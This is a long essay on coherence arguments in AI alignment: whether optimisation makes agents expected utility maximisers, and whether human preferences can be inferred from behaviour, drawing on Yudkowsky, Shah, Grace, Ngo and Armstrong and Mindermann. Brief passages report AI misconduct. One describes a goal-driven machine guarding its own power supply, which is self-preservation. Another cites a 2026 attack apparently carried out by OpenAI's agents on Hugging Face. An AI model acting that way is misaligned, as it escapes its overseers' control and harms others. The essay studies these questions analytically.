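A loss gives someone a reason to change an agent, but it does not change the agent by itself. Yudkowsky argues that strong and general optimisation will tend to eliminate behaviour that is clearly worse than an alternative that is easy to adopt. The optimising process need not involve any knowledge of the axioms, as long as it responds to particular losses. The traveller may notice that she has wasted $150 and resolve to do things differently. An AI's programmers may decide that they don't want it spending money on circular taxi rides. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would tend to strengthen the habit of staying put, and natural selection would favour creatures that had it. Yudkowsky limits these claims to cases where other things are equal and the fix does not take too much computation.

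*Agency and Coherence*, a forum post, quotes a later statement by Yudkowsky that training removes wasteful trades one at a time. An agent might trade five apples for something on Monday, trade that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trade the oranges for four apples. As training removes such trades, the agent's separate habits become consistent with one another. Yudkowsky thinks that enough of this local consistency amounts to imperfect utility maximisation, even if no mechanism in the agent enforces consistency overall.

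The post then describes hypothetical replicators born with random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Some replicators go in circles, eventually returning to the situation they started from. Others never return to an earlier situation, so they reach some situation more reliably, and selection favours them if that situation helps them reproduce. Once they are common, they can also exploit the ones that go in circles. Machine learning models mostly train alone, without rivals that could exploit their weaknesses, so the post predicts that the pressure on them will be weaker.

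Coherence can also slow an agent down. A comment under the post compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes 0.99 units but makes an incoherent move in 1% of its steps. If a single incoherent move loses the race, the faster agent wins a race of n steps with probability 0.99ⁿ, which stays above one half up to 68 steps. Selection for speed would therefore preserve the incoherence in short tasks and start to remove it only in longer ones.

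Bales argues that the drawbacks of removing every exploitable preference probably outweigh the benefits. An exploitable preference does no harm until something exploits it. An adversary would have to know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and have the means to do so. If the AI's circular preferences concerned a rare mineral, the adversary would need some of the mineral. An adversary set on robbing an AI could also lie to it, threaten it or use better knowledge of the stock market against it, and satisfying the axioms protects against none of this. Bales allows that ordinary events can lead an agent into a loss without any adversary, as the taxis do with the traveller. But to prevent that, an agent only needs to be free of the cycles it is likely to run into.

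On the other hand, the effort that goes into making an AI's preferences consistent could go into teaching it finance instead. Exact expected utility maximisation is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes finely enough between possible states of the world. Bales does not think this is decisive, since a system could use coarser descriptions or approximate the calculation, but both have drawbacks. AI Impacts lists further conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent has to detect the inconsistency, consider the risk worth its attention, treat the loss as a reason to become coherent and be able to alter its own preferences.

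### What the thesis falls back on

Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would take more computing power than any real agent has. By the rules of probability, two statements cannot be more likely to both be true than either one is alone. But an agent that considers a theorem alone may give it a 30% chance of being true. If it later considers the theorem together with a lemma that would help to prove it, it may see how a proof would go and give the pair 40%. An observer could notice that these estimates are inconsistent, even though the agent received no new evidence between them and never held both at once.

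Yudkowsky then offers two weaker theses. The first is that advanced agents will appear to people to strictly obey some bounded standard of rationality, which includes an account of uncertainty about logical facts. He finds this plausible but admits that leaving the standard unspecified is a large gap. The second is that people will not be able to predict any specific, large violation. If a person can work out with little effort that the agent will go wrong at a certain point, the agent can work it out too, and a violation serious enough for people to care about will be damaging enough for the agent to fix. He says that any practical conclusions should probably rest on the second thesis.

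He lists several loopholes in even the weaker theses. A process that produces an advanced agent might overlook a particular inconsistency, which could persist if the agent's own thinking also tolerated it. Some inconsistencies might do the agent no harm, so fixing them would not be worth even a tiny amount of computing power. So many mind designs are possible that he expects at least some highly optimised ones to be exceptions. There might also be a better decision theory than expected utility, since humans have not been looking for very long. He therefore advises against a safety plan that depends on AI becoming coherent, unless the plan has further safeguards.

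A powerful agent might also not be sufficiently optimised. Engineers could apply large amounts of computing power to known algorithms and then prevent the result from modifying itself or creating other agents. Such a system might be very capable and still visibly incoherent. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* (Yudkowsky and alexei, 2015) discusses the probability that an agent powerful enough to affect humanity's survival will have undergone "strong, general optimization pressures". Participants in a later forum discussion quote Yudkowsky's estimate on that page as 75%.

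The page gives two reasons to expect such agents to be highly optimised, either of which would be enough: practical ways of building a powerful agent tend to involve strong optimisation, and a powerful agent would probably optimise itself. The 75% is therefore the probability that a powerful agent meets the coherence thesis's condition, not the probability that it will be coherent. That leaves a 25% chance that the argument doesn't apply to such an agent.

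The 75% figure is hard to assess without knowing what it measures. A reader of Arbital's copy of the page asked for examples of strong, general optimisation pressures, and suggested that the phrase might mean a filter that selects for one trait over many generations, pressure along many different lines at once, or pressure towards becoming a general optimiser. One participant in the forum discussion would have put the probability above 95% on an ordinary reading, because he thought nobody creates a powerful agent by accident. But on that reading he could not see why known algorithms should be an exception, since some, such as the standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, are already highly optimised.

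### Four readings of "optimised"

The objection that critics usually make to Yudkowsky's thesis is that it is empty. Ngo takes this line in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), broadly agreeing with Rohin Shah that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Circularity would be a different fault. A thesis can rule out a good deal and still assume its conclusion in its premise. Whether this one does depends on the qualifier "sufficiently optimised", for which Yudkowsky gives no definition. It could mean any of the following:

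- The agent has no dominated behaviour left.
- Some process has improved the agent as judged by the agent's own preferences.
- Training, selection or programmers have improved the agent as judged by a criterion of theirs.
- The agent is highly competent on some independent measure.

If "sufficiently optimised" means that no dominated behaviour is left, the thesis is close to true by definition. Wherever the traveller stops, she could have reached an outcome she likes better, so an agent with no dominated behaviour cannot be like her. Saying that such an agent does not have circular preferences over its options therefore adds little. Getting from there to a full set of probabilities and utilities does take a theorem, and Bales shows that an argument from losses alone cannot establish continuity. But this mathematics gives no reason to think that any actual AI will be free of dominated behaviour.

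Yudkowsky relies on something like this reading in his last step, where he infers the appearance of coherence from the absence of visible, damaging violations. The argument is not circular if an earlier step shows independently that optimisation removes the violations.

On the most natural reading of Omohundro's definition of exploitation, the improvement is judged by the agent's own preferences. This fits AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, in which advanced AI avoids options that are worse "by its own lights". Yudkowsky needs this standard in his opening step, because the $150 counts as a loss to the traveller only if she wants money. The reading assumes that the agent has preferences, and that enough of them are consistent to serve as a standard for correcting the others. An agent without preferences about money, or about anything that money buys, would have no reason to regret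 the taxi rides.

Circular preferences can also give an agent a reason not to become coherent. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that is training a successor. A successor with transitive preferences must lack one of these three. Suppose it prefers A to C. It will then pay to have A instead of C, and the original AI, which prefers C, will see this as paying for a worse outcome. The traveller would have the same complaint about an assistant who ranked San Jose above Berkeley and spent $50 to get her there. The example assumes that the AI cares about which outcome happens and not about who brings it about. On that assumption, an agent that improves by its own standards need not become coherent. Where it does, the argument has taken the agent's initial preferences as given.

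The argument is no longer circular if "optimised" means optimised by someone else's criterion. A company that pays for the traveller's taxis has a reason to stop the circular rides whether or not she minds them, and this premise assumes nothing about her coherence. Yudkowsky mostly relies on this reading when he moves from losses to their removal, since programmers, reinforcement learning and natural selection all apply criteria from outside the agent.

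On this reading, however, the traveller's final preferences are products of the process that reformed her. One can break her circle by reversing any one of the three preferences. Suppose again that she starts in Berkeley with $1,000 and pays $50 for each move up her ranking:

| Preference reversed | New ranking, best first | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco over Berkeley | Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco | Berkeley, with $1,000 |
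| San Jose over San Francisco | San Francisco, Berkeley, San Jose | San Francisco, with $950 |
| Berkeley over San Jose | San Jose, San Francisco, Berkeley | San Jose, with $900 |

All three rankings are coherent, so none leads her in a circle. Neither the axioms nor her original preferences, which treat the three cities alike, give a reason to choose one ranking over another. A company that cared only about its taxi bill would train her to rank Berkeley first or not to care where she is. Her new preferences would be endogenous to the training and would reflect the company's aim of reducing that bill.

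The traveller's new preferences need not match the company's criterion either. If she now loves Berkeley, she keeps the bill down while she lives there, but she does not care about the bill. If the company moved her to San Jose, she would pay to go back. Bales makes a related point about current machine learning, which optimises a system in a training environment. This may give us reason to expect the system to approximate an expected utility maximiser in situations that resemble its training, but it gives us less reason to expect that elsewhere.

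The criterion might even favour incoherence. A taxi firm that trained the traveller to generate fares would want her to go in circles, so a sufficiently optimised passenger would have incoherent preferences and run out of money. This goes a little further than the exception Yudkowsky allows, for a process that overlooks some inconsistency, because the firm would be deliberately encouraging it. He could reply that a clever enough passenger would notice she was losing money and correct her preferences. She might well, but this reply again uses her own preferences as the standard.

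We can therefore conclude that the agent will be coherent by its own standards only if we also assume that a loss by the trainer's criterion is usually a loss to the agent too. This is plausible for money, time and energy, which are useful for almost any purpose. It is much less plausible for a taste in cities, or for anything else the agent values for its own sake and its trainers do not.

If "sufficiently optimised" means highly competent on an independent measure, the thesis becomes an empirical claim. One could test it by picking out the systems that are best at proving theorems or running businesses and checking whether they are coherent. The page with the 75% estimate starts from this reading, because it concerns agents that are "cognitively powerful". It then asserts that most of these agents will have been strongly optimised by some process, so the estimate is Yudkowsky's confidence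 in that link between competence and optimisation.

Bales collects some evidence against a tight connection between competence and coherence. Companies compete fiercely, yet many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose a board has three directors, and Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y from best to worst, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so the board's preferences are circular even though each director's are transitive. A democracy's preferences may also be circular over time, if one government prefers X to Y, the next Y to Z and the one after that Z to X. Bales infers that the danger of exploitation must be small in practice, or that these ways of deciding have benefits that outweigh it.

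He also cites research in which many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because more intelligent creatures make finer distinctions and form preferences about more things, and so have more ways to be inconsistent.

Bales describes these arguments as suggestive but not decisive, which seems about right. The voting example shows that boards can survive competition while using procedures that can produce circular preferences, but not that this happens often. A board that kept reversing itself at some expense would probably change its procedure. The comparison with animals is evidence against the assumption that intelligence always brings coherence, though coherence is easier for an animal with few preferences. Tests of coherence in language models are more direct evidence about AI than either argument.

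### Mistakes that people can foresee

Yudkowsky's best defence against the charge of circularity is that his claim about prediction is modest. He only has to show that people will be unable to identify a large, specific mistake before an advanced AI makes it, not that the AI has no dominated behaviour. Similarly, a chess program may well have weaknesses, but a weak player cannot name the move at which it will blunder.

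The claim is testable because it uses the human forecaster as an independent standard. She could write down a sequence of offers that she expects to cost a system money for nothing, and then make them. If the system accepted them all, the prediction would have failed for that system. Its defenders could reply that the system was not yet sufficiently optimised, but if their only grounds were the failure itself, they would have returned to the reading on which the thesis is true by definition. To avoid that, they would have to specify in advance how much training or competence is enough.

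On this interpretation, Yudkowsky and Bales hold similar views. Bales himself says that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the argument Bales criticises. He rejects the claim that capable AI will avoid all exploitation, but allows that optimisation may push it towards coherence, especially in situations that it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk. He also cites Yudkowsky's article for the idea that AI, since it will operate among humans, might become immune to the exploitation that humans are capable of.

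The modest claim also supports weaker conclusions. People may fail to foresee a mistake because there is none, or because they do not know the system well. A stranger who does not know the traveller's tastes cannot predict her taxi rides, but this is not evidence that she is coherent. Yudkowsky's claim is a good reason not to build a safety plan around a blunder that one merely hopes an AI will make. He also proposes that, if we cannot predict specific violations, we should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. He calls this an implicit assumption and says that he does not yet see a relevant case where it fails, but ignorance of the agent may be such a case. The modest claim still depends on the agent's preferences, because the agent has no reason to remove a violation that does not harm it.

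The third claim Bales rejects is that it would be informative to know that an AI acts like an expected utility maximiser. He describes an agent that pays a penny for each of three swaps, from an apple to a banana, then to a carrot and back to an apple. Its preferences look circular, but we can enlarge its utility function, as with the shopper who buys boots in January and ice cream in July. If the agent's utilities depend on the time of each trade, it has made no mistake. One could excuse the traveller in the same way.

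Bales concludes that the prediction becomes informative only with limits on the utility functions an AI might have. Yudkowsky's proviso about money is one such limit, and it makes the three taxi rides a mistake. Bales suggests looking for others in the way engineers build current AI systems, or in general considerations such as a tendency for successful agents to have simple goals. Both would be evidence about what an AI wants, which a coherence argument cannot provide. The traveller's designers may have intended one of her three repaired rankings, but she would pass a test for circular preferences with any of them.

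## A robot that only twitches and a person who makes mistakes: reading preferences off behaviour

If the traveller pays for three taxis and finishes where she began, an observer could conclude that her preferences are circular, or that she enjoys riding in taxis. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018) argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an explanation like the second is available for any behaviour. If he is right, we learn very little about what a system wants, or whether it wants anything, by finding a utility function that fits its behaviour.

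### A utility function for twitching

Shah starts from an agent's policy, which is a rule that gives its action in every situation it can meet. A situation here includes the whole history up to that point, so the action may depend on anything the agent has observed or done. Call the policy π, and let h be a complete history. Then define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π prescribes at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

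An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever its environment does. No history has a higher utility, so the agent maximises expected utility. Any policy that departs from π in a situation that could arise risks a utility of 0.

Suppose a robot can twitch its left or right arm at each of three steps, and its wiring makes it twitch left, right, right. If we assign this sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven possible sequences a utility of 0, the robot is a perfect maximiser. If an engineer rewires it to twitch right, left, left, a different utility function makes it a perfect maximiser again.

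Shah's formula gives a point for each prescribed action instead of scoring the whole history. A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with the same construction pointed out that this can fail when the robot's actions can end the process. For example, if the robot's second prescribed twitch knocks it off the bench and breaks it, the robot earns 2 points by following its wiring. If the other twitch would have kept it going for ten more steps, it could have earned 1 + 0 + 10 = 11, so it is not maximising its points. Scoring whole histories avoids this, because a history in which every action is the prescribed one scores 1 however short it is. Shah answered that he had assumed a process that never ends, for which either version works.

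The fitted function also differs from a desire to twitch. A clever machine that wanted to twitch as much as possible would have reason to guard its power supply, and could be dangerous. Motors connected to a random number generator do not guard their power supply. When they break, the function that fits their behaviour assigns the highest utility to histories in which they break at exactly that moment.

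Shah's other examples are an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A" and one that follows a randomly generated table. He doubts that they have preferences in the ordinary sense, and nobody can exploit them, because they have nothing they want to keep. They could still be intelligent in a way, if they contained an accurate model of the world that didn't influence their actions. Shah agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but points out that this is a fact about builders, and he is disputing the inference from intelligence alone to goals.

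The construction also weakens a common argument that AI is dangerous because maximising even a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function scores histories 1 or 0, and one score is changed so that a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe gets a 1. The function is now slightly wrong, but the resulting harm is only a stubbed toe. Shah thinks the worry is sound for functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. But those functions describe goals, and a coherence argument does not establish that an AI will have a function of that kind.

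### Why the circle disappears

The traveller's preferences looked circular because we treated "Berkeley" as the same outcome before and after her trip. If outcomes are whole histories, she had four to consider:

- h₀: she stays in Berkeley.
- h₁: she rides to San Francisco and stays there.
- h₂: she rides to San Francisco, then to San Jose, and stays there.
- h₃: she rides to San Francisco, to San Jose and back to Berkeley.

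Her three choices show that she prefers h₁ to h₀, h₂ to h₁ and h₃ to h₂. These preferences rank the histories in order, with h₃ at the top, so they don't violate transitivity. Yudkowsky's proviso that she would rather have $1,000 than $850 no longer makes her preferences inconsistent either. She can prefer more money whenever two histories are otherwise alike, but h₃ differs from h₀ because it contains three taxi rides. Many ordinary purchases have this form. A tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her.

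Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still has content, because it concerns preferences over lotteries, including many that the agent will never face. An observer, however, sees only one history. Without chance, the axioms require little more than a consistent ranking, and we can always produce one by placing what happened above what didn't.

In a later comment, Shah describes the theorem as a way to compress a description of choices. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to compare, but a ranking needs only 100 places, and 100 utilities are enough to determine the choice between any two of infinitely many lotteries. The robot's U compresses nothing, because one has to know the policy to write U down.

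A utility function may be informative only if it compresses the behaviour it describes. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez accepts that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some function, such as one that assigns 1 to the actual effects of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But he argues that if it is a *good idea* to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person modelling it. "It is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program, and it helps a spectator predict the moves. A utility function for the twitching robot is no more help in predicting the next twitch than its wiring diagram. If we allow only short utility functions, the claim that an AI maximises one has content again, but it is no longer a theorem, because somebody has to show that capable systems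 can be described this way.

### Snapshots of the world

A more common repair is to define outcomes as coarse states of the world, snapshots that record a few features such as the traveller's city and her money. Berkeley with $850 is then the same outcome however she got there, and if she wants money, her three rides are a mistake. Similarly, if the robot leaves the bench unchanged, no function of the bench's state can favour the sequence left, right, right over the others.

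The robot could still be indifferent between all states, and then any behaviour is as good as any other. Richard Ngo noted in his 2019 essay that we could rule out agents that are indifferent too often, but that someone would then have to judge how often is too often.

The restriction to states also excludes sensible aims. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. The state of the world at a single moment can't settle whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Shah's example is a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and would not be content to play the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who care about duty or character are also better described as having preferences over histories. If so, a definition of coherence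 that allows only preferences over states leaves out much of what people want, and is a poor basis for a utility function meant to represent their preferences.

The theorem holds for any set of outcomes, so it gives no reason for the restriction. A better justification comes from how agents are made. A commenter on Ngo's essay proposed grouping histories together when no optimising process in the world is likely to distinguish between them. No trainer, customer or rival cares whether the robot twitches left-right-right or right-left-left, so the two histories count as one outcome and no utility function can rank one above the other. This rule is principled, but it defines outcomes by what trainers and competitors care about, so it takes their preferences as given. Ngo replied that if an argument relies on facts about which goals to expect, appealing to coherence adds little.

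In 2026 the dispute resumed under Shah's post. A critic wrote that reinforcement learning based on later results would penalise going in circles, and would therefore remove a preference for circular histories. The critic cited the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out that July on the AI company Hugging Face, arguing that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to manage it. Someone else answered that the argument for danger has two parts: the agent cares about outcomes, and a competent agent that cares about outcomes is dangerous. Training can make an agent care about outcomes, but Shah's point was that something has to make it do so.

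This answer seems right. The critic has a good reason to expect goals in systems that engineers train by grading results. Shah himself has come to think that deep reinforcement learning is more likely to produce powerful AI, and therefore that powerful AI is more likely to be goal-directed. But the reason to expect goals is the training, which would shape the AI's preferences just as the company's training shaped the traveller's.

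### A conflict inside the machine

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that any behaviour could come from a coherent agent. But she argues that coherence arguments can still make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and the preferences and beliefs it actually has, so an observer cannot make an agent coherent by inventing a utility function for it.

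She calls the twitching creature Alex and supposes that it does have preferences, but none for twitching. Alex then has a reason to change, if it can notice the conflict and act on it, even though U fits its behaviour perfectly. In a more realistic case, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. The program might have wanted exactly that sequence of purchases. But if it likes better memberships and likes money, and weighs the two differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

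Grace expects an agent that becomes more coherent to keep preferences close to its original ones. A creature that treats a red ball as worth anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a fixed rate, such as twelve. It is unlikely to start caring about one particular sequence of trades, or about something unrelated like riding dolphins. Since inconsistent trading wastes effort, the creature will usually pursue balls more effectively once it is consistent. Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that it has not made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

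To show that preferences can differ from behaviour, Grace describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other couple cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither will let the other decide. Both cars are stationary, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

In the discussion under Grace's essay, Ngo replied that she had not satisfactorily described the internal features or pointed to anyone who had. In a footnote, Grace suggests that a preference would be a tendency to produce actions that favour some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances. This describes behaviour, so Shah's construction applies to it again. Ngo said he did not know what Grace's claim about reform meant for a real system, and he thought nobody else did either, but he did not say the claim was false.

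Ngo compared expected utility to health points in a video game, where a character dies at zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, answered that a theorem showing doctors how to ration care by health points would be a great advance even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it could help with rationing, but he would worry about a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible, because the concept is not defined at the level of cells and tissues. He thinks people who design AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake.

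Grace's example of the cars is convincing because we already know that each car contains two people who want things. With a machine, the dispute is about which parts want something. Her example does show that two mechanisms can behave alike now and differently later, so it is worth knowing what lies behind behaviour. But to call some of that a preference, we need a rule for picking out the relevant parts, and Ngo is right that Grace does not provide one.

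Shah and Grace ended up nearly agreeing. He had been attacking the step from "intelligent" to "has goals", while she was defending the step from having goals weakly to having them strongly. He accepted that her argument makes sense if the agent already cares about something, but neither knew how strong the effect would be.

### Splitting a person into aims and errors

We lose little by concluding that a robot that only twitches has no preferences. But people do seem to have preferences, and they also make mistakes, so an observer has to work out which of their actions show what they want. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. It represents what they want as a reward function, which scores actions step by step, and it usually assumes that the person acts optimally or makes only random errors.

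Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the person's rationality, biases and blunders. A pair is compatible with the policy π if

p(R) = π.

They assume that the observer already knows the person's policy π completely, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation. Even then, the observer still has to split π into a planner and a reward function.

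Three splits are always available. The first uses a reward function R_π that gives 1 to the action the person would take in each situation and 0 to every other action, which is the twitching robot's function applied step by step. A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward will turn R_π into π, so the person comes out as perfectly rational. The second uses the reward function −R_π and a planner that always takes the action with the lowest reward. This also produces π, but the person comes out as perfectly anti-rational and fails at everything she attempts. The third sets the reward to 0 everywhere and uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives, so the person is indifferent and acts as she does for no reason.

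The indifferent planner accounts for the same behaviour equally well with any other reward function. Any set of human preferences is therefore compatible with everything a person does or would do, if the planner can be chosen freely.

Nora, an invented person, sets her alarm for six every evening and stays in bed until eight every morning. In the evening she can set the alarm for six ("early") or eight ("late"), and in the morning she can get up at six ("early") or eight ("late"). Her policy is to choose "early" in the evening and "late" in the morning. The table lists five splits of this policy and, for each, the policy that would be best for her if that split were true.

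| Split | Reward function | Planner | Best policy (evening, morning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Early 1, late 0, at both times | Takes the higher-scoring action in the evening and the lower-scoring one in the morning | Early, early |
| Rational | 1 for early in the evening and for late in the morning, otherwise 0 | Always takes the highest-scoring action | Early, late |
| Anti-rational | −1 for early in the evening and for late in the morning, otherwise 0 | Always takes the lowest-scoring action | Late, early |
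| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and does what Nora does | Any |
| Weak-willed, signs reversed | Early −1, late 0, at both times | Takes the lower-scoring action in the evening and the higher-scoring one in the morning | Late, late |

All five planners produce exactly Nora's behaviour from their reward functions. Most people would choose the weak-willed split, and a machine using that split would get her out of bed at six. But each of the four possible policies is best according to some row of the table, so the machine can't use her behaviour to choose among them.

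Hedging doesn't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a machine does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. We can check this for Nora. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the machine loses at most 2 by choosing the wrong action in each situation, or 4 in all. If it chooses early with probability q in a situation, it loses 2q when early is worth −1 and late is worth 1, and 2(1 − q) when the values are reversed. At least one of these is 1 or more. Tossing a coin in each situation minimises the machine's greatest possible loss, which is then 2, half of 4.

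Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. Rewards, like utilities, can be rescaled without changing which behaviour is optimal. Several reward functions may also make the same behaviour optimal in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by seeing optimal behaviour in enough other environments. The ambiguity about Nora is worse because it remains even though the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

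### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might hope that "she wants to get up and is weak-willed" is simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of them.

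Their argument has two steps. Given any compatible pair, a short piece of code recovers the policy by running the planner on the reward function, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. In the other direction, another short piece of code turns the policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair. If K stands for complexity and c for the length of the extra code, then

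K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c.

The three degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest, even if the shortest account of Nora's behaviour includes her real wishes and weaknesses. The indifferent planner can contain that account as a subroutine for predicting what she will do, while the reward is still 0.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code. So the sensible account of a person has a counterpart of almost the same complexity in which she wants exactly the opposite.

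The informal version of the theorem adds that the degenerate pairs are *simpler* than the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann state this separately as a conjecture because they cannot prove it without a formal definition of a sensible split, which no one has. They define a sensible split as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and argue that these judgements contain a great deal of information. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what participants would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to include the size of this effect for each person and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais paradox in 1974, participants differed on the rational answer, and some changed their minds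 after hearing an argument.

The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it. Even if the sensible split were the simplest, its sign-reversed counterpart would be almost as simple. A small difference can still matter, because if each extra bit of code halves the probability of an explanation, ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But the number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and one can always construct a language in which the sensible split is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but admit that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. A margin of a few bits that depends on the choice of language is therefore weak evidence about whether Nora wants to get up.

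### Assumptions that choose a split

To get from behaviour to wishes, an observer needs a view about which planners are likely. In terms of probability,

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum is over all planners. The left-hand side is how well the wishes R explain the behaviour π. It has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed. Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs that fill this gap *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as acting well or badly given one's aims. They compare the problem to David Hume's claim that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

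The simplest such assumption is perfect rationality, which implies that Nora likes both setting alarms and sleeping through them. Noisy rationality allows for errors by making the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. This works well when errors are random, but it cannot represent a mistake that someone makes most of the time. Suppose Nora stays in bed on four mornings out of five. Because she gets up late four times as often as early, the model assigns getting up late a value that is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4. Another year of the same behaviour would only strengthen the conclusion that she prefers to sleep in.

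In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues took a different approach, inferring people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue whatever is immediate. The second bias fits Nora well. In the evening, the early start and the lie-in are both hours away, but at six in the morning the lie-in is immediate. A modeller who includes this bias can infer that she wants to get up, because the modeller has already decided that impatience is a fault in the planner. Another modeller could put it in the reward function as a taste for lying in bed at six o'clock, and both models would predict the same behaviour.

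Armstrong and Mindermann consider some broader assumptions. One is that human biases are the best use of limited brainpower in the environment where humans evolved. This requires people's goals to be roughly evolution's goals, an assumption they reject. They find more promise in work that starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to systematic errors, partly by training it on examples. But if the examples are labelled with the right reward function, someone must already have decided what the people in them wanted.

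Armstrong and Mindermann place most hope in the fact that people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. People face the same ambiguity as machines, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone, and a machine could perhaps use the same ones. That would probably be good enough for Nora, but less useful where people disagree, as Armstrong and Mindermann's evidence about cultures and individuals suggests they often do.

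### Whether there is something to find

The plan to give an AI a correct utility function assumes that there are human preferences to find. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is compatible with that assumption. Nora may well have a definite wish to get up at six, as a state of mind separate from the weakness that stops her acting on it. But the result rules out recovering that wish from any amount of her behaviour with no guide except simplicity. Engineers who use her behaviour to write her utility function will also be writing in their view of which of her actions are mistakes, and if that view is wrong, they cannot find out from more data of the same kind.

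Armstrong and Mindermann are not entirely consistent about what the observer has failed to find. Their summary refers to the "true" decomposition, which implies that one exists, but their argument refers only to a reasonable decomposition, meaning one that fits human judgement. If human judgement varies, there may be several reasonable decompositions of the same person, and which one an AI adopts will depend partly on whose judgement it learned from. The preferences it serves would then be partly a product of the method used to infer them.

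Evidence about the brain might reveal preferences better than behaviour does, since the result applies only to behaviour. A scientist who could trace how Nora's brain produces her decisions might find something that represents getting up as desirable, and something else that overrides it at six in the morning. But the scientist would need a reason to call the first a preference and the second a failure of planning, rather than calling them two conflicting preferences. Ngo raised the same difficulty about machines.

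Asking Nora what she wants would not settle which split is right, because her answers are part of her behaviour and all five splits already account for them. On the anti-rational split, for instance, she says the opposite of what would serve her. Taking her at her word means assuming that she knows what she wants and says so. This is a reasonable assumption about most people most of the time, but it does not always yield a single answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. Someone who interviewed Nora at ten in the evening about her mornings might record a different reward function from someone who woke her at six to ask.

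## A buyer who does not rank two pizza toppings: whether optimisation fills gaps in preferences

Every reward function in Nora's table gives a number to each action she might take, so it ranks every pair of actions, even if the ranking is a tie. But preferences can have gaps. Suppose a buyer prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between either of them and anchovy. We can describe her with two utility functions, D and J, and say she prefers one pizza to another only when both functions give the first a higher number. The numbers below come from *Why Not Subagents?*, a forum post by the agent-theory researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell.

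| Pizza | D | J |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

No single utility function fits this buyer, who prefers pepperoni to mushroom but does not rank anchovy against either. If we treat the unranked pairs as ties, anchovy has the same utility as mushroom and the same utility as pepperoni. Mushroom and pepperoni must then have equal utility, which contradicts her preference for pepperoni. Her preferences violate completeness, the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

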